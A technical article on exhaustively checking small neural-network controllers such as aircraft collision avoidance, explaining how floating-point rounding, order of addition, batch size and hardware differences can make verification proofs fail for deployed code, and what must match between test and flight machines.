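| HalfCheetah (two legs, runs in a plane) | 17 | 8 | 2¹³⁶ | over 10²⁴ years |
| Humanoid | 376 | 4 | 2¹⁵⁰⁴ | about 10⁴³⁶ years |

Only Walker2d has few enough inputs to enumerate in practice. Running all of them would take about four hours on a hundred GPUs, 32 years on one core, and more than 11,000 years on the small chip that Kresse and Lampert designed for Walker2d.

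Hopper might be feasible with a different design. Kresse and Lampert wanted a small circuit, so they first minimised the bits inside the network, then the width of its layers, and finally the bits of the inputs. Someone who wants to enumerate the inputs would do better to reverse that order, because a wider network makes the check only proportionally slower, while adding one bit to each of the 11 inputs makes it 2,048 times as slow. In an earlier experiment with layers of 256 neurons, Kresse and Lampert found that 3 bits throughout, including the inputs, were generally enough to match full precision, with HalfCheetah the only major exception. If that holds for Hopper, the check takes 2³³ runs. A network of that width is about as large as Jia and Rinard's large one, and at that network's speed one core would finish in two to three hours.

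Kresse and Lampert also note that readings from real sensors typically arrive as integers. If the network uses those readings directly, it already has a finite number of possible inputs, so an exhaustive check requires no added rounding or other change to the controller. However, five 12-bit sensors have 2⁶⁰ combinations, which would take 23 years to check on one GPU. Many controllers also use inputs that software calculates from several past readings, such as a smoothed speed, and these can take many more values than the sensor readings themselves.

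### Ways to make the set smaller

An uneven grid greatly reduces the number of inputs to check, and verification remains exact. If HorizontalCAS kept its smallest distance step, 25 ft, out to 56,000 ft, it would need 2,241 distance values instead of 32, and the full grid would grow from 860,672 points to 60 million.

Jia and Rinard suggest rounding strongly correlated inputs together, so that the grid does not need every combination of their values. This could also work when the precision needed in one input depends on the value of another. In HorizontalCAS, a bearing step of 9 degrees corresponds to about 4 ft sideways at a distance of 25 ft, but to 8,800 ft at 56,000 ft. A designer could use steps of 45 degrees for distances up to 500 ft and keep 9 degrees beyond that, which would reduce the number of distance and bearing pairs from 1,312 to 992. The check remains exact as long as the aircraft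 uses the same rounding function q. But the coarser rounding merges points of the training table, so the accuracy measured on the table no longer applies, and 45 degrees may be too coarse for good control.

Dropping combinations that cannot occur is riskier. Many of Walker2d's 2⁵¹ inputs probably describe poses that the robot's body cannot take. Leaving them out is exact if somebody has proved that the network never receives them, or if the software detects them in operation and uses a fallback instead of the network. Never seeing them in simulation is not enough. A proof about the robot's body must also cover the sensors, because a faulty sensor can report an impossible pose.

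Symmetry can halve the number of inputs to check, but only if the deployed code enforces it. Mirror-image encounters between two aircraft should produce mirror-image advisories, but a trained network may not do this. Suppose the software converts every encounter with an intruder on the left into its mirror image, runs the network, and then swaps left and right in the advisory. Checking every encounter with an intruder on the right then verifies both sides exactly. Without that conversion, the same check covers only half the inputs.

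Some tests can skip inputs because a proof about the function covers them. *Inexactness and Correction of Floating-Point Reciprocal, Division and Square Root* (2024) describes a test of every 32-bit floating-point number between 1 and 2, with up to eight possible errors from an earlier step for each, or at most 67 million cases. In division, multiplying either number by a power of two changes only the exponent of the result, unless the result becomes too large or too small, so a proof can extend a test like this to other ranges. This shortcut does not work for networks with biases, because scaling their inputs by a power of two can change more than the exponent of the output.

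Manino and colleagues used another such shortcut for Hopfield networks, which restore the signs of a corrupted list of numbers. Up to 31 inputs could vary freely, which gives far too many combinations to enumerate. In the real-valued model, the output of these networks never falls when an input rises, so they ran only the lowest and the highest input and took the two outputs as limits. But half of the networks use SoftSign, which can decrease slightly in 32-bit arithmetic as its input rises, so this does not strictly prove that the code stays within those limits.

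One pass can also check many specifications exactly, but storing the outputs takes memory. All five scores for every grid point of one HorizontalCAS network fit in about 17 MB. For five 8-bit inputs, the scores would fill 22 TB, so it is better to test every specification during the pass and store only the failures.

The runs are independent, so a team can also split them among any number of machines. The result is exact if the shares cover every input and every machine computes the deployed function. A job that crashes leaves some inputs unchecked, so the program that collects the results should count the completed runs and report "safe" only if the total is N.

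## Why a proof about the mathematical model may fail for the running code

Most symbolic verifiers, which analyse a network's layers instead of running it, prove their results for the real-valued model and not for the deployed function, which Szász and colleagues write as

r(x; θ, E)

where x is the input, θ stands for the weights and biases, and E is the environment that runs the network. E fixes the precision of the numbers, the rounding mode, the order of the operations and any randomness, such as parallel units that finish in a different order each time. The real-valued model f(x; θ) does not depend on E. The same weights therefore define one real-valued model but a different deployed function for each environment. If E includes randomness, r can take several values for the same input, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them.

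### Theoretical and practical soundness

Many verifiers compute lower and upper bounds on each output over a region, then check whether everything between them satisfies the specification. Szász and colleagues call such a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the value of f, even though the verifier computes with floating-point numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every value that r can take in the environment where the network will run.

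Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding affects both the verifier's calculations and the network's execution. A verifier can deal with its own rounding by calculating with exact fractions, or by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. That makes it theoretically sound, but its proof is still about the mathematical model f.

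Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, and the specification requires the result to be at least 0.5. The exact sum is 1, so even a verifier with perfect precision reports "safe". Code that adds the numbers in this order in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0, which violates the specification.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that a verifier has to model rounding instead of striving for precision, because rounding is part of what the network does. Jia and Rinard (2020) note in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that a proof from an exact solver holds only for an exact implementation of the network, and they knew of no deep-learning library that provided one.

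### Interval bounds and the order of a sum

Interval arithmetic is the standard way to make a verifier theoretically sound. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds outwards after every operation. The table shows what happens to the three-number sum in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Order of addition | Result of the code | Interval computed in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
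| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| (1 − 16,777,216) + 16,777,216 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

In the top row, the exact value of the first sum is 16,777,217. The nearest representable numbers are 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so the verifier uses both as bounds. Subtracting 16,777,216 gives the interval from 0 to 2. The other two orders involve no rounding, so their intervals contain only 1.

All three intervals contain the real sum, so all three are theoretically sound. However, if the verifier adds in one of the lower two orders while the aircraft uses the top order, the verifier proves that the result is 1 but the aircraft computes 0.

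Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the deployed code adds in a fixed order and the verifier uses the same order. The bounds hold because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If both inputs of an addition lie within their intervals, the exact sum lies between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds, so the rounded sum lies between those two sums rounded outward. The same argument then applies to the next addition.

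The verifier also has to use the same precision as the code. 64-bit arithmetic can represent 16,777,217, so a 64-bit verifier gets an interval from 1 to 1 in every order of evaluation. These bounds are tighter than the 32-bit ones and exclude the 0 that the 32-bit code returns.

If the order of addition is unknown to the verifier or varies between runs, interval bounds are not practically sound in general. In this example the interval from 0 to 2 happens to contain the results of all three orders, but obtaining it requires knowing which order to choose. Trying every order is feasible only for very short sums. A neuron with 50 products and a bias has 51 numbers to add, and code could add them one at a time in nearly 10⁶⁶ orders.

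### Networks that work in one environment and fail in another

To test whether this matters for real verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The altered networks classified 98.11 per cent of the images correctly in one environment and 0.11 per cent in another. Depending on the network, the environments differed in precision, software library, device or just the number of images in the batch.

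An accuracy of 0.11 per cent means that the networks misclassified almost every digit, whereas random guessing would get about 10 per cent right. Szász and colleagues found that none of the ten verifier configurations they tested was practically sound. A verifier that ignores the environment returns the same verdict for both environments, but "safe" cannot be true in both when the network classifies nearly every image differently between them.

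The batch result matters for enumeration because a sweep runs the network on large batches, whereas in flight the network processes one state at a time. For an ordinary network, this difference would change at most the last few digits of a score. The experiment used networks built to fail, so it does not show that such failures are common. But a sound verifier must be right about every network it accepts, so one such failure is enough to show that a verifier is unsound.

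### Two earlier demonstrations

In 2020, Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to defeat MIPVerify, a verifier designed to be exact for the real-valued model, without tampering with the weights. They trained two small networks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and sampled 32 images for each. The specification required every image within a small distance of a sampled image to get the same class. They ran the networks with five implementations from the PyTorch library, two on a processor and three on a graphics card, which made 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a nearby image that got a different class, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such image.

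One implementation, which uses the faster Winograd method with its larger rounding errors, failed in this way in 32 of 64 cases. The other four failed in 50 of 256. The search deliberately chose images that the verifier could only just verify as safe, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. However, some searches found no failure only because the verifier ran out of time.

Jia and Rinard also changed a single pixel by up to a millionth and measured the scores. No ReLU neuron switched on or off, so the scores in the real-valued model would have changed linearly with the pixel. The measured scores fluctuated irregularly instead.

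Zombori and colleagues designed networks to mislead the verifier MIPVerify. The networks and MIPVerify used the same 64-bit format, but the verifier's solver could add numbers in a different order. Because of rounding, the verifier then missed a whole range of inputs for which the network gave a different answer. With the basic design, the verifier was wrong at every setting they tried, with each of three solvers. They showed that such a design can give a network hidden behaviour that verification misses completely.

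In Zombori and colleagues' attack, the verifier's own rounding caused the error, so a theoretically sound verifier would have found the hidden range. Theoretical soundness does not protect against Szász and colleagues' networks, which respond to the environment they run in. Zombori and colleagues also proposed changing the weights by very small amounts as a defence. This works against their own design, but they expected that other numerical attacks would be possible.

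### How SoftSign starts to decrease

Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on, even without long sums or an adversary. SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), should never decrease as x increases, but in Manino and colleagues' 32-bit counterexample it is lower at 15.00000286 than at 15. The table shows the calculation for 15 and the next three representable numbers.

| x | Exact SoftSign | 1 + x after rounding | Computed SoftSign |
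|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000095 | 0.937500004 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15.00000191 | 0.937500007 | 16.00000191 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 0.937500011 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

Adding 1 takes x past 16, where the gaps between representable numbers are twice as wide as just below 16. In the second row, 1 + x falls halfway between two representable numbers and the processor rounds it down to 16, which makes the denominator too small and the result too large. In the last row, 1 + x rounds up, so the denominator is too large and the result drops below its value at 15.

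The mathematical SoftSign function never decreases, so a verifier may bound its output over an interval by evaluating only the two ends. The deployed code returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, so the verifier would conclude that every output on this interval lies between these two values. However, the code returns 0.93750006 for an input just above 15. The error is only about 0.00000006, but it invalidates the proof, and later layers could amplify it.

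Verifying the C code directly would in principle avoid this, because software verifiers model floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers on the 912 problems in their benchmark. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11 per cent of the problems and a wrong one for 3 per cent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

### Whether tiny differences matter without an adversary

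A team that trained its own controller may reply that nobody has tampered with it and that ordinary rounding errors are too small to matter. Murray's experiments mostly support this. The experiments tested a certifier, which is a verifier that proves all inputs within a distance ε of a given input get the same class. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, and its code comes with a formal proof of correctness.

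Murray first searched three normally trained 32-bit networks for any failure and found some in each, but at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. People usually test these networks at distances of 0.14 to 0.3, where a search starting from every certified test image found no failures. The certifier tends to overestimate how much a network's scores can change, and most images passed by a wide margin, so the rounding errors were too small to cause a failure.

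A verifier that is exact for the real-valued model has no such slack, so its proofs are more likely to fail for the running code, as the MIPVerify failures show. Jia and Rinard tried CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, on the MNIST images. It proved 29 of the 32 original images safe but none of the borderline images that MIPVerify had accepted. The looser bounds made CROWN less complete, but in this test they also kept it from repeating MIPVerify's mistakes.

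The search at the usual distances was an attack, which can miss failures, so some may still exist there. Murray also altered the MNIST network to make its rounding errors about a million times as large. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, because the alteration made almost no difference in real arithmetic. This time the search found failures for 24 of those images. Similar alterations to the other two networks gave 204 and 370 failures. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it does not take the size of the rounding errors into account.

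A proof about the mathematical model also holds for the deployed function if, everywhere in the region, the required advisory scores better than every other advisory by much more than the rounding error. This is probably true of most properties of a normally trained network, unless the region reaches almost exactly to the line where the network changes its advice. But a verdict of "safe" includes neither the size of the gap between scores nor a bound on the rounding error, and a team that relies on the rounding being harmless needs both.

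### Adding a margin for rounding error

Let m(x) be the margin by which the required advisory beats its best rival in the real-valued model, and let m̂(x) be the same margin in the deployed function. Suppose a proof about the arithmetic shows that the two margins never differ by more than δ in the region. If a symbolic verifier then proves that m(x) > δ throughout the region, the deployed function always outputs the required advisory there.

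The number δ has to come from a proof. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing it, for example by verifying a network for a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. A guessed margin can be far too small if the rounding errors are unusually large, as in the altered networks.

*A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020), an early paper on such bounds, computed one in a fraction of a second for a two-layer network from a pendulum-control problem. For classifiers, it compared the bound with the gap between the two highest scores to find the lowest precision at which the network could safely run.

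Murray turns the idea into a check that covers every input within a distance ε of x:

m̂(x) − L·ε − (δ₁ + δ₂) > 0

L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the real-valued gap can change per unit of distance. The error bound δ₁ applies at x, and δ₂ applies to all the inputs around it. The check starts from the gap the deployed code computes at x. Subtracting δ₁ gives a lower limit on the real-valued gap at x, subtracting L·ε gives a lower limit on the real-valued gap at the surrounding inputs, and subtracting δ₂ gives a lower limit on the deployed gap at those inputs.

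For example, if the code computes a gap of 0.5, the Lipschitz constant L is 2 and ε is 0.2, then 0.1 is left for rounding error. The check succeeds if both error bounds are 0.03 and fails if both are 0.06. The check has to go through the real-number model because the deployed function has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can make its outputs differ by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

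The error bounds come from working through the layers in order. If D is the largest possible error after a layer, then

D(this layer) = α · D(previous layer) + β

where α limits how much the layer can amplify an error it receives, and β limits the new rounding error. The first layer receives no error, because the check covers only inputs that the format can represent. β depends on u, the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. In a sum of n products, the error is at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition.

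The absolute values of the three numbers from before add up to about 33.6 million, and there are two additions, so such a bound limits the error to about 4. The result must then lie between −3 and 5. This interval is much wider than those in the earlier table, but it holds for every order of addition.

The margin makes the verifier less complete, because some safe inputs no longer pass. Murray measured the share of test inputs that the certifier could prove safe with and without the margin. Smaller margins can still be sound if the network is also run in 64-bit arithmetic and the difference between the two runs is measured.

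| Data | Real-valued check only | With rounding margin | With margin reduced by 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. CIFAR-10 is the exception mainly because its inputs are very large relative to ε, and rounding errors grow with the values the network processes. Another network with the same architecture but a different task lost only 1.16 percentage points.

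In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified no inputs on any of the networks. The bounds are useful only when n·u is far below 1, where n is the number of inputs to a layer and u is the unit roundoff. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 3,072 inputs, n·u is 1.5 in 16-bit arithmetic. For a layer with 50 inputs, as in ACAS Xu networks, it is about 0.000003 in 32-bit arithmetic. ACAS Xu networks are therefore well within the useful range by this measure, although Murray did not test any.

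How a verifier accounts for rounding also greatly affects how much it can prove. GPUPoly adds a rounding term to each product in its analysis, and these terms build up with the width and depth of the network. Murray compared the tools by the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool proved safe. For Fashion MNIST, GPUPoly's share fell from 49.43 to 17.49 per cent once it allowed for 32-bit rounding, even though the comparison undercounted its rounding errors. On the same dataset, the share for Murray's own method with rounding was 99 per cent of its share with real arithmetic.

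Tolerances based on measured errors can be much smaller than worst-case bounds. *TAO* (2025) combines both to check whether another machine computed a network's output correctly. Measured tolerances suit that purpose, but the error on a new input could exceed them, so they do not make a safety proof practically sound.

### What these proofs assume about the hardware

A proof with a margin still depends on assumptions about the machine's arithmetic, though they are weaker than assuming it is perfect. Murray assumes that the machine follows the IEEE 754 standard, rounds every operation to the nearest representable number, and keeps very small results instead of replacing them with zero. Some software, including TensorFlow's 32-bit code, does replace them. An extension of the theory covers this case, but a proof assistant has checked only the rest of the theory. Overflow would invalidate the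 error bounds, so the certifier checks separately that it cannot occur.

The proof requires an activation function that adds no rounding of its own. ReLU meets this condition because it returns either its input or zero, but SoftSign, sigmoid and tanh do not. The proof holds for any order of addition, so it still applies after a library update that only reorders the sums. It does not cover specialised hardware routines, low-precision accelerators or operators that merge several steps. Jia and Rinard had warned earlier that error bounds derived for ordinary sums may not hold for the Winograd method, which calculates the result differently. The certifier that produced the results above is an ordinary Python program, and only the theory behind it has a machine-checked proof.

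*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines a network's arithmetic inside Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. A user writes a network once, and TorchLean can interpret it over real numbers, intervals or 32-bit floating-point numbers. The 32-bit version specifies every bit of the result, including special values such as infinity. George and colleagues prove that, as long as no overflow or invalid value occurs, each basic operation gives the exact result rounded to 32 bits. This connects the bit-level definition to rules for adding up rounding errors across a whole network.

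A proof in TorchLean is about the arithmetic that Lean defines. It is a separate assumption that a real processor or graphics card behaves the same way. For graphics cards, TorchLean requires the user to state the conditions, such as the rounding mode, the order of the sums and whether the routine is deterministic. If the agreement has been tested but not proved, TorchLean records it as an assumption. Some of its own results rely on such assumptions. For example, on a set of image-classification problems, the checker used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean cannot prove theorems about.

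Running the bit-level definition is also slow. In one step of a search for a neural controller, ordinary Python code took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean's 32-bit version took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. With the same slowdown, a grid that ordinary code enumerates in half a second would take about eleven hours.

Enumeration can also use a rounding margin. While the loop runs the network on each grid point, it can record the gap between the best two scores. With ε set to 0, Murray's check requires this gap to be larger than twice the error bound at that point. If it is, all machines that meet the arithmetic assumptions will choose the same advisory there, even if their scores differ in the last few bits. A machine needs to reproduce the original calculation exactly only at the points that fail this check.

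## What must match between the machine that checks and the machine that flies

An enumeration run on a workstation applies to the aircraft only if the flight computer produces the same advisory at every grid point. A gap between the scores larger than the rounding margin guarantees this, but only on hardware that meets the assumptions behind the error bound. If the gap is too small or the hardware doesn't meet those assumptions, the safest course is to make the two machines agree in every output bit.

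*OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit, distinguishes determinism from reproducibility. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine in the same environment, and reproducible if it returns the same bits on different hardware. The "deterministic mode" of a machine-learning framework provides only determinism. That is enough to justify running each input once, but the results apply to another machine only if the computation is also reproducible.

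### What can change an output bit

The main cause of mismatches is the order in which numbers are added, since floating-point addition is not associative. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Python library NumPy uses different orders on different processors when it multiplies an 8-by-8 matrix by a vector. On an Intel Xeon E5-2690 v4 and an AMD EPYC 7V13, it adds the even-numbered and odd-numbered products separately and then combines the two totals. On an Intel Xeon Silver 4210, it adds all eight in sequence. NumPy's plain summation function used the same order on all three, so processors that match on one function may still differ on another.

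Batch size can also change the order of addition. A GPU that receives a single input may split each sum among many units so that fewer sit idle, but with thousands of inputs it can compute each sum on one unit. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) calls a kernel (a routine that a library runs on the GPU) batch invariant if the output for an input does not depend on what else is in the batch. The usual kernels for large language models are not batch invariant. Rewriting them to use a fixed order reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20 per cent.

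A fused multiply-add computes a·b + c and rounds once, while separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02. Subtracting 1.02 then gives 0, but a fused instruction keeps the full product and gives 0.0001. Many compilers choose between the two automatically, depending on their settings and the processor.

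Compiler flags can permit larger changes. The "fast math" option of common C compilers lets them reorder sums as if addition were associative. The same source code can then give different results at different optimisation levels, as Laguna (2023) illustrates with a real program in *Mitigating Numerical Inconsistencies and Exceptions in Heterogeneous HPC Systems*.

Machines also differ in how they treat very small numbers. Below about 10⁻³⁸, the 32-bit format has only subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant digits. Some hardware replaces them with zero to save time. In a controller with ReLU neurons this hardly ever matters, because rounding removes the difference if the same sum includes even one term of ordinary size.

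The mathematics library matters for functions such as exp and tanh, because the IEEE 754 standard only recommends correct rounding for them, whereas it fixes the result of an addition or a multiplication to the last bit. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) lists these functions among the reasons platforms disagree. A ReLU network doesn't call such functions. The code that computes the intruder's bearing does, but it runs before the inputs are rounded, so a last-bit difference there can only move a reading near a rounding threshold to the neighbouring grid point, which the full sweep has also checked. That move can still matter if a specification's region ends at the threshold.

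Finally, the library may choose its kernels at run time. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes how software selects a kernel to match the processor's features, so the network's designer does not control the order of the network's sums. The same paper cites the documentation of cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural network library, which does not guarantee bitwise reproducibility across GPU architectures for any routine. Frameworks may also merge several layers into one step, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. A network file does not specify these choices. Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the common exchange format, leaves out most implementation details.

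A small controller can avoid most of these problems. If its developers write the network as plain C loops with a fixed order of addition, stop the compiler from reordering or fusing operations, and keep subnormal numbers, every processor that follows IEEE 754 with the same rounding mode should return the same bits. The code runs somewhat slower, but still fast enough for a system that issues one advisory per second.

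### How often platforms disagree

In the broadest measurement, reported in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran trained image classifiers on 75 platforms with the same version of TensorFlow and the same inputs. For a single network and input, the platforms returned up to 26 different sets of class scores. The 64 CPU platforms produced 3 to 16 of these, depending on the network, and the 11 GPU platforms produced 8 to 10.

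Each CPU platform was deterministic, and most of the differences between platforms came from the width of their vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. The number of cores also affected the output. Nine processor families gave five different results with two cores but only three with 16, because each core's share of the work had become too small for the widest instructions. An Intel Ice Lake machine gave different outputs with two and four cores, so using the same processor model does not guarantee the same result.

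On GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same platform. TensorFlow timed each available convolution algorithm once, just before the first inference, and kept the fastest, so other traffic on the machine could change which one it chose. In 33 runs of the same network on one NVIDIA P100, it chose six different combinations of algorithms and produced four different results. ACAS Xu networks have no convolutions, but any library that chooses kernels by timing them can produce results that vary between runs in the same way.

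Changing the precision did not reliably make platforms agree. Across 14 CPU configurations, one network gave nine different results in 32-bit arithmetic, four in 64-bit and three in 16-bit. Coarser rounding hid many differences, but the choice of platforms that then agreed seemed haphazard.

The predicted class rarely changed on natural images. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, that a numerical difference matters only if it changes the top answer. But a controller's scores can tie or nearly tie wherever its advice switches, and a sweep of the whole grid includes all such points.

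Language models have since made the problem more visible, because one changed word affects everything after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a reasoning model gave materially different answers depending on the batch size and the number and type of GPUs, even though it always chose the most likely next word.

This has led to several ways of making inference reproducible. The software behind *OPEN-1B* can recompute any step of the pretraining run on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple hardware, and x86 and ARM processors. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes RepDL, a library that combines correct rounding with sums whose results do not depend on the order of addition. Another option is an accumulator wide enough that no addition has to round. For 64-bit numbers, that takes 2,098 bits for a sum and 4,288 for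 a sum of products. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* does the whole calculation in integers and reports identical bits across hardware for models including a frontier language model.

Some accelerators are already deterministic. According to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), the engine in Apple's M1 chip returned the same bytes in 200 repeats, after an independent recompile, and at batch sizes from 1 to 128, because the compiled program fixes the order of addition. A large-batch sweep on such a chip is therefore a fair test of single runs on the same chip, but results may still differ on a different chip.

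### Number formats and matrix units

| Format | Does the order of a sum matter? | What else can differ |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers with 32-bit sums | No, without overflow | Rescaling between layers |
| 32-bit floats on an ordinary processor | Yes | Fused operations, subnormal numbers, mathematics library |
| 16-bit floats on a matrix unit | Yes, between groups of products | Group size, digits kept, rounding mode |
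| 8-bit floats on a matrix unit | Yes, between groups of products | The same, with larger differences |

Modern GPUs multiply low-precision matrices in special circuits, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores and AMD calls Matrix Cores. Neither company documents the circuits' exact arithmetic. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, worked it out for ten GPU architectures by feeding them test inputs. On NVIDIA hardware, the circuit typically computes a group of products exactly, finds the largest exponent among them and the running total, shifts every term to that scale, cuts off the digits that no longer fit, and adds the results. The order of products within a group does not matter, but group size and precision differ between GPUs. An NVIDIA V100 adds 4 products at a time and keeps 23 binary digits after the point, an A100 adds 8 and keeps 24, and an H100 adds 16 and keeps 25.

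When adding products of 8-bit floats, the H100 keeps only 13 binary digits, and its successor, the B200, keeps 25. Suppose a neuron adds 1 and sixteen products of 2⁻¹⁴ each. The H100 cuts every small product to zero and returns 1. The B200 keeps them all and returns 1 + 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1.001. This gap is far larger than the usual disagreement in the last bit of a 32-bit number.

With 16-bit inputs, AMD's MI300X rounds down, whereas most other hardware rounds towards zero or to the nearest number. For 2,048 × 2,048 − 2,048 × 2,048 − 0.000001, it returns −0.25, while a circuit using either of the more common rounding modes returns 0. Results can also differ when equal products come from different factors. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) found that when a V100 adds two tiny numbers to 2.25, they affect the result if the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 but are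 lost if it came from 1 × 2.25.

Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) conclude in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that no software setting can make matrix units give the same results on different devices. A team that runs the sweep on a GPU but flies the controller on other hardware should therefore keep the GPU's matrix units switched off.

### One integer layer under three rounding rules

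Integer addition gives the same result in every order as long as the sum doesn't overflow. The largest product of two signed 8-bit integers is 16,384, so a 32-bit sum can hold 131,071 of them, and an ACAS Xu neuron adds only 50. A 16-bit sum can overflow with just two products. If the hardware wraps the sum around, the result is wrong but still the same in every order. If the hardware saturates (stops at the largest value, 32,767), the order matters. For example, 30,000 + 10,000 − 20,000 gives 12,767, while 30,000 − 20,000 + 10,000 gives 20,000.

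Between layers, the software has to scale the 32-bit sums back down to 8 bits, and this step rounds. Take a layer with inputs 5 and 3 and two neurons, A and B:

A = 2·5 + 4·3 − 2 = 20

B = 3·5 + 5·3 − 2 = 28

Both sums are positive, so ReLU does not change them. The layer then divides them by 8, which gives 2.5 and 3.5. The next layer computes a score of 3A for weak left and 2B for weak right, and the controller picks the action with the higher score.

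| Rule for rounding | A | B | Weak left, 3A | Weak right, 2B | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves away from zero | 3 | 4 | 9 | 8 | Weak left |
| Halves to the even neighbour | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Weak right |
| Always down | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | A tie |

All three rules are common. C's round function rounds halves away from zero, Python's built-in round takes them to the even neighbour, and shifting an integer three bits to the right, the way to divide by 8 that takes the least computation, rounds down. With the shift, the advisory depends on which score the code reads first. The library's rounding rule can therefore change whether the aircraft turns left or right, even though the weights, inputs and sums are identical on all three lines.

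Scaling in two steps can also change the result. Dividing 19 by 8 gives 2.375, which rounds to 2. Dividing by 4 first gives 4.75, which rounds to 5, and dividing that by 2 gives 2.5, which rounds to 3 if halves round up. Most scale factors are not powers of two, so a library's developers also have to choose how many digits of the factor to store.

Kresse and Lampert's circuits avoid rescaling arithmetic by comparing the sum with stored thresholds and outputting the level it falls into. With the first rule in the table, the thresholds for A would be 4, 12, 20 and so on, and a sum of 20 reaches the third level. The thresholds are part of the design, so the results don't depend on a library's choice of rule. Another implementation can copy the thresholds and get the same results.

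With integers, the two machines need to match only in the width of the sums, the overflow behaviour, the scale factors and the rounding rule, including the handling of ties.

### Four places to run the sweep

The speeds below are for a network the size of Jia and Rinard's small one.

| Where | What the verdict covers | What remains assumed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework, large batches | The framework's code on that machine at that batch size | The flight code picks the same advisories | 2.2 million runs/s on one core |
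| Flight C code on a workstation | The source code as the workstation's compiler translated it | The target's compiler and processor give the same bits | About 90,000 runs/s for a simple loop |
| Bit-accurate simulator | The flight program as the simulator executes it | The simulator matches the chip | Often thousands of times slower than native code |
| Target device | The flight program on that unit | Other units behave the same way | About 1,000 to several million runs/s |

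The framework is convenient for finding failures during development, but it is the weakest basis for a final verdict because it may differ from the flight code in every respect listed so far.

Compiling the flight code for a workstation removes the framework and its choice of kernels from the check. Assuming a billion multiplications and additions per second, the workstation can run the code 90,000 times per second and cover all 860,672 grid points in about nine seconds. A programmer can safely speed this up by using vector instructions to process several grid points at once, because each point's sums keep their order.

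Running the check on the target processor leaves almost nothing to assume about the arithmetic. The test program should call the same compiled network as the flight software, with the same processor settings. The device should generate the grid points itself and send back only the failures, because sending every input and output over the data link may take longer than running the network. If it also sends a checksum of all its output bits, the team can compare that with a workstation's checksum to see whether the two machines agree on the whole grid.

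The time needed to run the network once depends on the device. A microcontroller that runs at 100 MHz and needs eight clock cycles per multiply-add takes about 1 ms for an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters. A dedicated circuit might deliver one result per cycle.

| Inputs | Runs | 1 ms per run | 1 µs per run | One run per cycle at 100 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS grid, one network | 860,672 | 14 minutes | 0.9 seconds | 9 ms |
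| All states in the ACAS Xu tables | 450 million | 5 days | 7.5 minutes | 4.5 seconds |
| One 32-bit number | 2³² | 50 days | 72 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Five 8-bit inputs | 2⁴⁰ | 35 years | 13 days | 3 hours |

Collision avoidance on a rounded grid is therefore easy to check on the flight computer itself, even a slow one. The job takes 14 minutes per network, so there is little reason to accept a weaker check.

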